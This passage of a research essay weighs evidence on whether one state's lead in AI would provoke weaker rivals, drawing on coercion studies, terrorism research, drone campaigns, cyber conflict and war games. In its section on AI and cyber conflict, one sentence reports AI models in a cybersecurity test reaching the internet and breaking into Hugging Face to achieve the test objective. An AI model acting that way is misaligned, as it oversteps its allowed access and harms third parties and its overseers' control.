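| Any state without that nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

Sechser had offered an explanation the year before in *Goliath's Curse* (2010), where he argued that a state that gives in also shows that it can be pushed around. Suppose the target would lose 3 by meeting a demand and 5 by going to war. It should give in if it expects no further demands. If it expects two more like the first, giving in would mean losing 9, and it does better to fight now if that would end the demands. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer compensation. Sechser thinks strong challengers are especially likely to underestimate the target's fear of further demands and so to offer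 too little. In his example, Finland refused in 1939 to hand over land near Leningrad, although Stalin offered a larger area elsewhere in return, and the Soviet Union invaded.

Weaker states face a commitment problem because they cannot be sure that a stronger state will stop making demands once they give in. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examined more than 200 threats and found that targets give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats more believable but makes its promises to stop there less believable. Their survey experiment, in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China, supported this argument. The severity of the demand also matters. According to the introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War*,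 strong states sometimes ask for so much that giving in would endanger the weaker state's survival.

On this evidence, an AI leader would need to back a promise of non-interference with something a laggard could check, such as limits on the leader's own forces.

Sechser presents the figures in the table as simple comparisons, without controls. Strong states may ask for more than weak ones do. They may also threaten openly only after a quiet request has failed, which would leave the easy successes out of the data. Sechser acknowledges a 2009 finding by Beardsley and Asal that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often.

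The figures give less reason to expect laggards to make concessions, but they do not show that superiority provokes attacks, because refusing a demand is not the same as escalating. Outmatched states also seldom threaten stronger ones. Of the 242 pairs of challenger and target in the data, only 16 involved a minor power threatening a major one. Challengers that spent less than their targets succeeded 60% of the time, but presumably they chose their moments carefully, so a laggard that demanded an end to the leader's AI programme could not count on similar odds.

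### Is a sole superpower good for peace?

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that this situation would last and would be peaceful as long as Washington stayed involved abroad. He reasoned that no other state would challenge the United States because none could hope to win, and that the United States could settle quarrels between the rest. His argument applies the prediction that superiority discourages challenges to the whole world.

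Monteiro disagreed in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He accepted that war between great powers had become impossible while there was only one, but pointed out that this one, the United States, was constantly at war. It had spent 13 of the 22 years since 1990 (59%) fighting in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, whereas great powers had spent 18% of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, and 16% during the Cold War.

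Monteiro blames the lack of a rival sponsor. During the Cold War, a small state that felt threatened by one superpower could turn to the other, and each superpower knew that a local war might draw the other in. A small state facing a sole superpower has nobody to turn to. It cannot be sure that the superpower will leave it alone, so it may try to arm itself, and the superpower may then attack to stop it. When stronger states bombed nuclear programmes, events followed much the same sequence.

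The gap between 59% and 16% partly reflects how Monteiro counted. He averaged over all the great powers of each period, and after 1990 the United States was the only one. During the Cold War it fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, which comes to 13 of 44 years, or 30%. The share of years the United States spent at war therefore roughly doubled rather than quadrupled. Four wars are also a very small sample for estimating a rate, and Monteiro himself says the period is too short to test his theory.

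Wohlforth replied in *Article Review 17* (2012) that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful on record by almost any other measure, including the number of wars, the number of people killed and a state's chance of being at war in a given year. He called Monteiro's measure a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He also doubted that the theory could explain the long counterinsurgency campaigns in those two countries, which accounted for more than 90% of the cost and casualties of American wars since 1990. Alliances with a second superpower would not necessarily have made small states safer, because rival sponsors often prolonged local wars.

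Another critic objected that American domestic politics might explain these wars better than the distribution of power. Monteiro answered that a dominant state needs regional allies, and that those allies' hostile neighbors are then more likely to defy the dominant state. In his 2014 book *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, he still expected American dominance to bring frequent conflict.

Wohlforth and Monteiro could both be right, since Wohlforth measures how violent the whole world is and Monteiro measures how often the strongest state fights. Anyone planning for one country to lead in AI needs both measures. Monteiro argues that any nuclear power, even North Korea, can deter a sole superpower. On his theory, a country leading in AI would be most likely to fight countries without nuclear weapons that try to get them or some substitute. China and Russia would join that group only if AI took away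 their ability to retaliate.

### Is terrorism a weapon of the weak?

In *The Causes of Terrorism* (1981), the political scientist Martha Crenshaw argued that terrorism is a logical choice for an opposition group when the government is far more powerful, since a few people can carry it out cheaply. If she is right, a widening AI gap should produce more terrorism.

*Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?* (Fortna, 2023) systematically tested whether weaker rebel groups are more likely to use terrorism, using data on which groups deliberately and indiscriminately attack civilians. The study covered all rebel organisations from 1970 to 2013 and measured their strength in many ways (*Is Terrorism a "Weapon of the Weak"?*, 2022). Weaker groups were no more likely than stronger ones to use terrorism. Fighting capacity, popular support and control of territory were among the measures that made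 no difference (Political Violence at a Glance). By a few measures, weaker groups used less terrorism. For example, rebels close to defeat may be less likely to turn to it.

Fortna compares rebels with other rebels, nearly all of whom are weaker than the government they fight. The comparison can show that a very weak group behaves much like a moderately weak one, but not how either would behave if it were as strong as the government. The study also leaves out cells too small to fight a civil war, which Crenshaw's argument fits best. Still, if a growing gap in strength bred terrorism, some trace of that should appear among rebel groups, and Fortna found virtually none.

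Terrorism also rarely achieves its policy goals. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms looked at 28 groups that the US government had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. They achieved 3 of their 42 policy goals, or 7%, and all the successes went to groups that mostly attacked military targets. Groups that win quickly may never be designated, so the sample may understate how often terrorism succeeds.

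Fortna's earlier work avoids that problem by comparing rebels who used terrorism with rebels who did not. It covered 104 groups in large civil wars since 1989, according to Hot Air's *Does terrorism work?* (2015). Fortna concluded that terrorism is cheap and makes a group hard to wipe out, but is "useless for taking or holding territory".

Groups may persist with terrorism anyway because it keeps the organisation alive or gives members a sense of belonging. Those motives have little to do with the balance of power, which would help explain Fortna's results. If so, a lopsided AI advantage would change the amount of terrorism less than most people expect.

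None of these studies covers the case that matters most for rivalry between states, in which a lagging government arms terrorists to hurt the leading state from a distance. That government's reasons would differ from the terrorists'. It would not need to win territory, and it might be satisfied if the attacks used up the leading state's money and attention.

### Drones over Pakistan

Studies of the American drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas come closest to measuring what happens when a technologically superior state fights armed groups that lack comparable weapons. Starting in 2004, the CIA flew drones over areas where militants had been fairly safe, and the militants could rarely shoot them down. Some observers predicted that the strikes would break up the groups, while others predicted the strikes would help them recruit.

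In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi compared the region's districts week by week from 2007 to 2011. Militants carried out fewer and less deadly attacks in districts and weeks with drone strikes. They also killed fewer tribal elders, whom they often accused of siding with the government. But the CIA did not choose its targets at random, and if it tended to strike when militants were gathering for an attack, attacks might have fallen afterward anyway. The method also cannot detect any recruitment that anger over the strikes might cause years later.

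In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore studied the programme's constant surveillance as well as its strikes. They estimated that the programme reduced insurgent attacks in the affected area by 9 to 13 a month and casualties by 51 to 86 a month, from about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month beforehand. The damage done by the strikes could not account for so large a drop, and Mir and Moore attributed much of it to fear. Militants who thought a drone might be overhead used their phones less, travelled less and suspected one another of spying.

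Anouk Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2021) compared what groups did after a drone strike killed the leader it targeted with what they did after a strike missed. This comparison is useful because whether a strike hit was partly luck. Groups carried out more attacks after losing a leader. A likely reason is that leaders hold back their followers from violence.

These findings can be reconciled, because constant surveillance can make it hard for a group to organise, while killing its leader makes the survivors less disciplined. The evidence is therefore against the idea that technological superiority in itself provokes violence, at least in the short run and in the place under surveillance, but using it to kill leaders did seem to do so. The same pattern may apply to conflicts between states, where the side with better AI might use it to track an opponent's commanders.

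The studies covered only attacks in Pakistan, so they missed any revenge attacks elsewhere. In December 2009 a suicide bomber killed seven CIA employees at a base in Khost, Afghanistan, after recording a video that called for revenge for a Pakistani Taliban leader killed by a drone. In May 2010 Faisal Shahzad, who had trained with the same group, left a car bomb in New York's Times Square that failed to go off, and later cited drone strikes as a motive. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but they are what one would expect if pressure in one place pushed some militants towards softer targets.

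### Whether AI gives armed groups new means

In all these studies, the weaker side was limited to rifles, homemade bombs and its own skill. Fearon worries that AI could give many more groups access to weapons that can kill huge numbers of people. Averages from the past would then mislead, because the restraint of most rebel groups would matter little if one in a hundred wanted mass killing and could carry it out.

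Lack of skill has been a barrier to terrorists using chemical and biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and university-trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. It did produce the nerve gas sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a purer agent spread efficiently might have killed.

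The best direct test of whether AI lowers this barrier is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by Hong and colleagues. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave half of them AI models and the internet, and the rest the internet alone. They all worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could be chance too.

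The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they did not help at all, because only nine people finished, too few to detect a modest benefit. It also provides no evidence about people who already have training, as Aum's scientists did, and might need help with only one or two steps.

AI models have also advanced since the trial by Hong and colleagues. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns known agents. In November, Anthropic judged that its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new agents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give warning of a sudden jump in capability.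 Treating a model as over a threshold is a precaution and does not show that a beginner could build a weapon with it. Nobody has published a similar trial with models this strong.

Anthropic can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users, but nobody can do that with a model once people have downloaded it. If open-weight models stay no more than eight months behind the best American ones in biology, a downloadable model as capable as Opus 5.5 could appear by the middle of 2027. Groups would then gain capabilities the leader developed without having to steal them, whether or not they resented its superiority.

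## The record of cyber conflict between unequal states

In peacetime, weaker states have hacked stronger rivals but have not bombed their nuclear sites. Iran and North Korea have both wiped computers at companies inside the United States, and Washington did not respond to either attack with force. Bargaining theory is one reason to expect such attacks, since a state that cannot sustain a war may still be able to carry out sabotage. Cyber conflict is therefore good evidence of how an outmatched state uses a cheap weapon when it can deny having used it.

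### Stuxnet and Iran's reply

In the best-known case, the stronger side moved first. According to Zero Day's *Going Nuclear*, a timeline by the journalist Kim Zetter, the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to sabotage the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. They released one version in 2007 and another in 2009 and 2010. Neither government has officially admitted it. *Stuxnet (2010)*, an entry by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, records that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges between late 2009 and early 2010. The damage did not last, and by late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed.

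Iran invested heavily in hacking after security researchers identified the worm in 2010, the researcher Silas Cutler told Axios (*Iran's history of hacking and being hacked*, 2019). In August 2012 a virus erased the data on three-quarters of the corporate computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and left an image of a burning American flag, according to a timeline from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). A month later a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters began flooding American banks' websites with traffic to make them unusable. In February 2014 hackers wiped computers at Las Vegas Sands, an American casino company. US officials blamed Iran for all three attacks.

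The best evidence on Iran's motives is an April 2013 memo, NSA's *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, which Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency. It cites intercepted communications indicating that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. Those activities went beyond Stuxnet. Assassins had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, for instance, and the West had tightened sanctions. The memo links the Aramco attack to something else, an attack on Iran's own oil industry four months earlier. Each Iranian attack had a more recent grievance behind it than Stuxnet:

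| Attack | Time since Stuxnet's damage | More recent grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, August 2012 | 2½ years | Hackers wiped computers in Iran's oil industry in April 2012 |
| American banks, from September 2012 | 2½ years | Sanctions cut Iranian banks off from the main international payment network in March 2012 |
| Las Vegas Sands, February 2014 | 4 years | The company's owner, Sheldon Adelson, suggested in October 2013 that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning |

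Stuxnet was therefore probably one cause of the bank attacks, but it had little to do with the casino. It does not fully explain why Iran built up its hacking forces. A group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army had already defaced Twitter in December 2009, after mass protests over that year's election. Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Cyber Threat* (2018) lists Iranian civil society among the targets of the country's hackers. The Iranian government feared its own citizens and had reason to hire hackers even without Stuxnet, though Stuxnet probably made it spend more and choose targets further abroad.

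Iran chose softer targets than the governments that had attacked it. It hit commercial banks, a casino and the oil company of an American partner rather than the NSA or the Israeli armed forces, which were better protected. Using a front group did little to hide Iran's role. American officials publicly blamed hackers tied to Tehran within weeks of the first bank attacks, and in 2016 the Justice Department indicted seven Iranians. The front group may still have been useful, because it let both governments treat the attacks as something less than an act of war.

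Iran was responding to attacks on itself. The United States had been far ahead in computing for decades without provoking a similar response. American drones over Pakistan likewise seemed to provoke violence mainly when they killed militant leaders. Attacking a rival also shows it how such attacks work. The NSA memo noted Iran's "clear ability to learn" from others' actions, and The Intercept (2015), which published the memo, reported American worries that Western cyberattacks had helped Iran improve its own.

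### North Korea's thefts and threats

North Korea has used hacking both to coerce and to raise money. In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures, leaked its emails and threatened cinemas that showed *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong Un. Sony cancelled the film's wide release. It reversed course less than a week later, after President Obama called the cancellation a mistake, and released the film online and in a few hundred cinemas.

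Obama blamed North Korea's leadership for the attack. The evidence came from implants the NSA had been placing in North Korean computers since 2010, according to TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015). The United States' large technical lead let it identify the attacker but did not prevent the attack.

The thefts have been more successful. North Korean hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Around 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest such exchange. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group they call TraderTraitor (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The sum is roughly a fifth of North Korea's annual output as estimated by South Korea's central bank, although the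 thieves will struggle to turn all of it into usable money. American agencies say such thefts have become a major source of funding for the country's weapons (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

AI played a part, but not because North Korea had better AI than its victim. After an investigation, Binance described months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told the Jerusalem Post in November 2026 that the tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI.

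Sanctions and military weakness help to explain why North Korea steals. But its victims include the central bank of Bangladesh, a poor country with no quarrel with Pyongyang, and the sums have grown along with the cryptocurrency market. The government seems to steal because it needs cash and has found an easy way to get it, which fits the prediction that a lead in AI changes little. The thefts may still matter for an AI race, because the money could pay for computing power or stolen chips, and because cryptocurrency exchanges are easier to rob than governments.

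### Volt Typhoon: access without attack

In May 2023 Microsoft and Western governments exposed a Chinese hacking group they call Volt Typhoon. It had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water systems, and in February 2024 US agencies said it had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Because the group took little of intelligence value, the agencies judged that China was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis, most likely one over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken* repeats this assessment. Beijing denies involvement.

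The current AI gap cannot be the original cause, because the access dates from early 2019 at the latest, before ChatGPT and before the United States first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. Stronger states do this too. In June 2019 American officials disclosed that they had planted malware in Russia's power grid as a deterrent, according to the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019).

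The access would matter most if relations collapsed. American officials who found an intruder in a port's computers during a quiet year would treat it as a nuisance to remove, but during a Taiwan crisis they might take it as a sign that war was about to start. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, examines a crisis between the United States and China because, if hacking can cause escalation by itself, it is most likely to do so there. A state that is behind in AI might similarly break into a leading state's data centres years before deciding whether to damage them, and the leading state would have to guess at its intentions.

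### What the incident data show

Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and Benjamin Jensen have compiled one of the main lists of cyber operations between rival states. Writing for the Cato Institute in 2019, Valeriano and Jensen examined 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. In 89 of them, about a third, the target responded with a cyber operation of its own within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. Targets usually matched the severity of the original operation or stayed below it. No response scored above 6 on the researchers' 10-point severity scale, where scores of 7 and above imply deaths and lasting national damage.

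The United States, the strongest state, carried out 25 of the 35 more serious retaliations, in response to repeated Russian and Chinese operations. Jensen and Valeriano also object to calling cyber operations weapons of the weak, because nuclear-armed states launch most of the operations that do not come from Iran. But having nuclear weapons is a poor measure of strength, since North Korea has them too.

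Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes an updated list of 433 cyber incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61% of them, disruption such as flooding a website 28%, and more serious damage to networks about 11%. The researchers again found no incident with a severity above 6. The share of operations that won any concession fell from 4.5% in the previous version to 2.8%. Both shares equal about 12 operations, so the 167 added incidents brought no additional concessions. Hacking is a poor way to make a rival change its policy, and a state that is behind in AI would have little precedent for using it to force the leader to stop its AI programme.

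The figures on retaliation count only a target's responses against its attacker within one year. They would miss Iran's reply to Stuxnet, the attack on Aramco, which came two and a half years after the damage at Natanz and hit a third country. They also leave out responses other than cyberattacks. After Iranian hackers attacked Albania's government in 2022, for example, Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered asking NATO to treat the attack as one on the whole alliance. The underlying list also omits criminal incidents and any that remain secret.

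Valeriano and Jensen would call cyber operations escalatory if most of them drew retaliation more severe than the original operation. That is a high bar, because cyber operations would be dangerous even if only one in hundreds led to war. No cyberattack started a war between 2000 and 2020, but 21 years is too short a record to statistically rule out a risk as high as one war every seven years.

### Why hacking has seldom led to war

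Erica and Shawn Lonergan have made the fullest case that hacking is a poor tool for escalation. In a 2019 article, which the Saltzman Institute at Columbia University summarises, they traced this to four features of cyber operations:

- A state that wants to retaliate may have no way into a suitable network at that moment.
- The effects of an attack are uncertain and usually small.
- An attack can reveal tools and access that would have been more useful for spying.
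- Because hacking does limited damage, victims rarely think it worth answering with bombs.

*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2023) develops the argument at book length. Governments also hack as a substitute for force. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia answered with economic threats and attacks on Turkish websites. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States carried out a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes.

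*The Subversive Trilemma*, by Lennart Maschmeyer, argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effects and control over them, because they depend on secretly exploiting systems that others built and run. Improving one tends to weaken the others. Russia's operations against Ukraine show this trade-off. In December 2015, after months of preparation, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours. In June 2017 their NotPetya malware spread much faster and did far more damage, but it escaped from Ukraine and hit companies worldwide, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. Maschmeyer studied five such operations and concluded that they gave Russia little strategic benefit, although Ukraine was much the weaker side.

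Maschmeyer (2022) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that hacking becomes less attractive as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. Stopping a rival's AI breakthrough would be both. A lagging state that learned of a breakthrough 60 days ahead would probably not have enough time to break in, so it has a reason to gain access early and keep it, as Volt Typhoon did.

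These explanations rest mostly on evidence from calm periods. Michael Fischerkeller, one of the experts consulted for *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (Gambrill and Schroeder, 2022), accepts that hacking has not been escalatory in day-to-day competition but sees no evidence that the same holds in a military crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that because cyberattacks work best as a surprise, a government that thinks war is likely anyway may be tempted to use them early. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, Russia disabled a satellite internet service that Ukraine's army used. The attack did not cause the war, which Moscow had already decided on, but it shows when a state is willing to use access it has been saving.

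### Whether AI has changed the pattern

If AI does the skilled work that makes hacking slow, attackers could become faster without doing less damage. That would weaken Maschmeyer's trade-off, though probably least for control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, to achieve the test's objective. A government that attacked with such a system might hit targets it never chose.

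Attacks rose in autumn 2026. The expected increase had not appeared by mid-September, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

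The British centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. This supports the view that AI gives more people the means to attack, but it is little evidence of whether superiority provokes them. The timing is some evidence against provocation, because the rise began around the time that Zhipu's downloadable model roughly caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building attack tools. If a widening gap had driven the attacks, they should have risen in spring, when Mythos Preview appeared and the gap was larger.

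Many more attackers would also make it harder to tell a criminal gang from a hostile state. Governments showed restraint in the past partly because they had time to work out who had attacked them and how much it mattered. A government that faces hundreds of simultaneous intrusions in a crisis will have less time and may blame the wrong rival.

### How China reacted to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models allow a short before-and-after comparison of one rival, China. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That month the US government blocked a Mythos model over safety, then two weeks later allowed Anthropic to supply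 some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). China could see that the US led in a military ability it had no legal way to buy.

Chinese security companies and elite state universities responded by building up their own defences and offensive tools, creating autonomous AI agents and training specialists, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* that officials met Alibaba and ByteDance in July to discuss restricting access to China's best models. Stan (2026) wrote in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that the Chinese government championed open AI abroad while privately fearing a closed American model.

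The fear became public in September, when Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and warned of serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. He also attacked export controls and closed models, and called AI an "international public good". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in the same month Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that the best models should be open and cheap. Liu was speaking for himself, but DeepSeek does release its models openly.

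Some people in China used the leader's products. In September, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The company did not say that the group worked for the state.

So far, China has reacted to Mythos mostly by trying to catch up and protecting what it has. That is mild evidence against the prediction that a lead provokes drastic acts, but the lead was small and China had good reason to think it could close the gap. Much of the reporting comes from the trade press, and a covert response could stay hidden for a long time. Iran's best-known reply to Western sabotage came two and a half years after the damage at Natanz, and by December 2026 only eight months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

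## War games and survey experiments

No state yet has the kind of AI lead that strategists fear, so researchers have studied how people respond to hypothetical crises. In a war game, players act as officials or commanders and decide what to do as events unfold. In a survey experiment, each respondent reads one of several versions of a short scenario and says how the government should respond.

War games and survey experiments allow comparisons that history does not. Nobody can rerun 1941 without the US oil embargo on Japan, but a researcher can write two versions of an invented crisis that differ in one fact and randomly assign participants to one or the other. If the two groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the changed fact caused the difference. The researcher also sees every decision not to attack, most of which are missing from archives.

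The main weakness of war games is that players face no real consequences, even if they start a nuclear war. Players also have to accept the scenario. If the organisers say that a rival's AI is about to transform the balance of power, players can't dismiss this as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect real policymakers to do for now. Games may therefore suggest that governments would act earlier than they really would.

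Many games are rehearsals rather than experiments. RAND has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others for disruption from advanced AI, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Sunnylands (2026) describes a May 2026 retreat whose guests included senior officials from six federal agencies and whose programme included a "cyber surprise" exercise. In July, at the think tank CSIS, members of Congress responded to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. These exercises involve people who might advise a president in a real crisis, but unless the organisers compare different versions of a scenario, nobody can tell which feature of it influenced the players' choices.

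### How people want to answer a cyberattack

If a lagging country sabotages the leader's AI, the danger of war depends partly on how angry the leader's public becomes. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks. Respondents were less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack than to the other kinds, even when they thought it had done about as much harm.

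One explanation is that cyberattacks are usually covert. *Responding to uncertainty* used a survey experiment that varied how certain the government was about the attacker and when it found out, and concludes that covertness affects support for retaliation more than the type of attack or the damage does. Another description of survey results, Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), reports that support for retaliation depended on how certain the government was. In a survey of 2,025 people, respondents compared pairs of attacks, such as one that intelligence agencies were 70% sure came from China and one they were 40% sure came from Britain.

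Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack in kind but become willing to go further as economic damage and deaths mount. Sabotage that corrupts a training run might therefore anger the public much less than sabotage that cuts power to a region and kills hospital patients.

Experienced players also seem to treat hacking as a mild option. *Deescalation pathways and disruptive technology* reports that in earlier simulations by Jensen and Valeriano, players who chose cyber responses did so to calm a crisis more often than not. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reports that Americans might also put extra pressure on their leaders to keep a cyber conflict from getting out of hand.

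These results fit the historical record of cyber conflict between states. They also make sabotage look less risky to a state that has fallen behind, which might make it more common. But the results come almost entirely from asking people how a victim should respond, so they provide no evidence on whether falling behind makes a state want to attack.

### Hacking nuclear command in a game

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) comes closer to testing a lopsided advantage. In its war game, 580 players acted as the leaders of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. Some teams learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Teams that could hack the enemy were roughly in the position of an AI leader, and teams with a vulnerable system were roughly in that of a laggard.

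Schneider and colleagues found that fear of hacking created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, although many strategists would expect teams vulnerable to hacking to fire before they lost control of their weapons. The vulnerable teams were inclined to automate launches or give subordinates the authority to fire. The researchers saw more danger in the teams that could hack the enemy, because overconfidence in this ability encouraged those teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

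This is the best experimental evidence on the subject, and it counts against the simplest version of the claim that superiority provokes rivals. The vulnerable side responded with the riskier protective measures that outmatched states considered during the Cold War, not with aggression, while the stronger side did more to raise the risk of deliberate attack. Burdette and Demelash reached a similar conclusion through theory, judging an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one.

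The game covered only the crisis, so it could not capture a lagging side's fear of falling further behind over several years. The organisers also told teams what they could hack, whereas a real general would have to rely on a secret tool that nobody had fully tested. The general might be less confident than the players, or more confident after years of assurances that the tool worked.

### When a rival's AI is a mystery

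CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises from early 2023 that directly tested the effects of AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised Green, a fictional nuclear-armed country whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group was told how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government.

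Both groups faced the same scripted moves by Purple. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it launched widespread strikes, hit Green's early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The players chose their responses from a list of diplomatic, military, economic and information measures.

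| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest choices in the first round, mostly diplomacy and intelligence gathering | 10 | 4 |
| Mid-range choices in the first round | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Preferred military target | The systems that help Purple's leaders decide | Purple's weapons |
| Response to the large strikes | Limited strikes | Harsher strikes, still non-nuclear |

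Only the difference in the last row, on the response to the large strikes, was statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in the overall force of their first responses, their choice of targets or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Players who did not know about Purple's AI argued for a heavy blow that might end the fighting quickly.

CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities did not change how players managed the crisis, and urged officials to "stop worrying about Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Twenty-nine players are too few to support that much confidence. With about 15 players in each group, if half of one group had picked a hostile option, roughly nine in ten of the other would have had to pick it for a standard test to reliably detect the difference. Players in the same room also discussed their choices, so one persuasive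 person could have swayed several others.

The experiment varied what the players knew about Purple's AI, not how far ahead it was. Purple would have attacked whatever Green did, so the game could not show whether an AI gap leads a rival to attack. CSIS suggests repeating the experiment with different levels of AI capability and more players from outside the United States.

The one significant difference is relevant to an AI race because companies can train models in private and armed forces hide how they use them. The results suggest that this secrecy has little effect during the diplomatic stage of a crisis but leads people to attack more forcefully once fighting starts. The leader in such a race might therefore benefit from showing its rival roughly what its AI can do, except where that would reveal a cyberweapon.

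### Losing a war over Taiwan

*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) examines what a nuclear state does when it starts to lose. CSIS ran 15 iterations of a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028, with 85 participants in all. Teams played operational commanders who could recommend nuclear strikes or a settlement. The organisers varied whether the United States could strike mainland China and how China's nuclear forces were set up.

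In 12 games the China team faced a crisis as its invasion began to fail, usually in the third to fifth week, as it lost the ships that supplied the landing. Seven of these teams recommended nuclear weapons, typically between 12 and 30. Many regarded a decisive defeat as a threat to the survival of the Chinese Communist Party. The outcome then depended on the American team:

| American response to Chinese nuclear use | Games | Outcome |
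|---|---|---|
| Withdrew | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked cities, or targets inside them | 3 | Global nuclear war |
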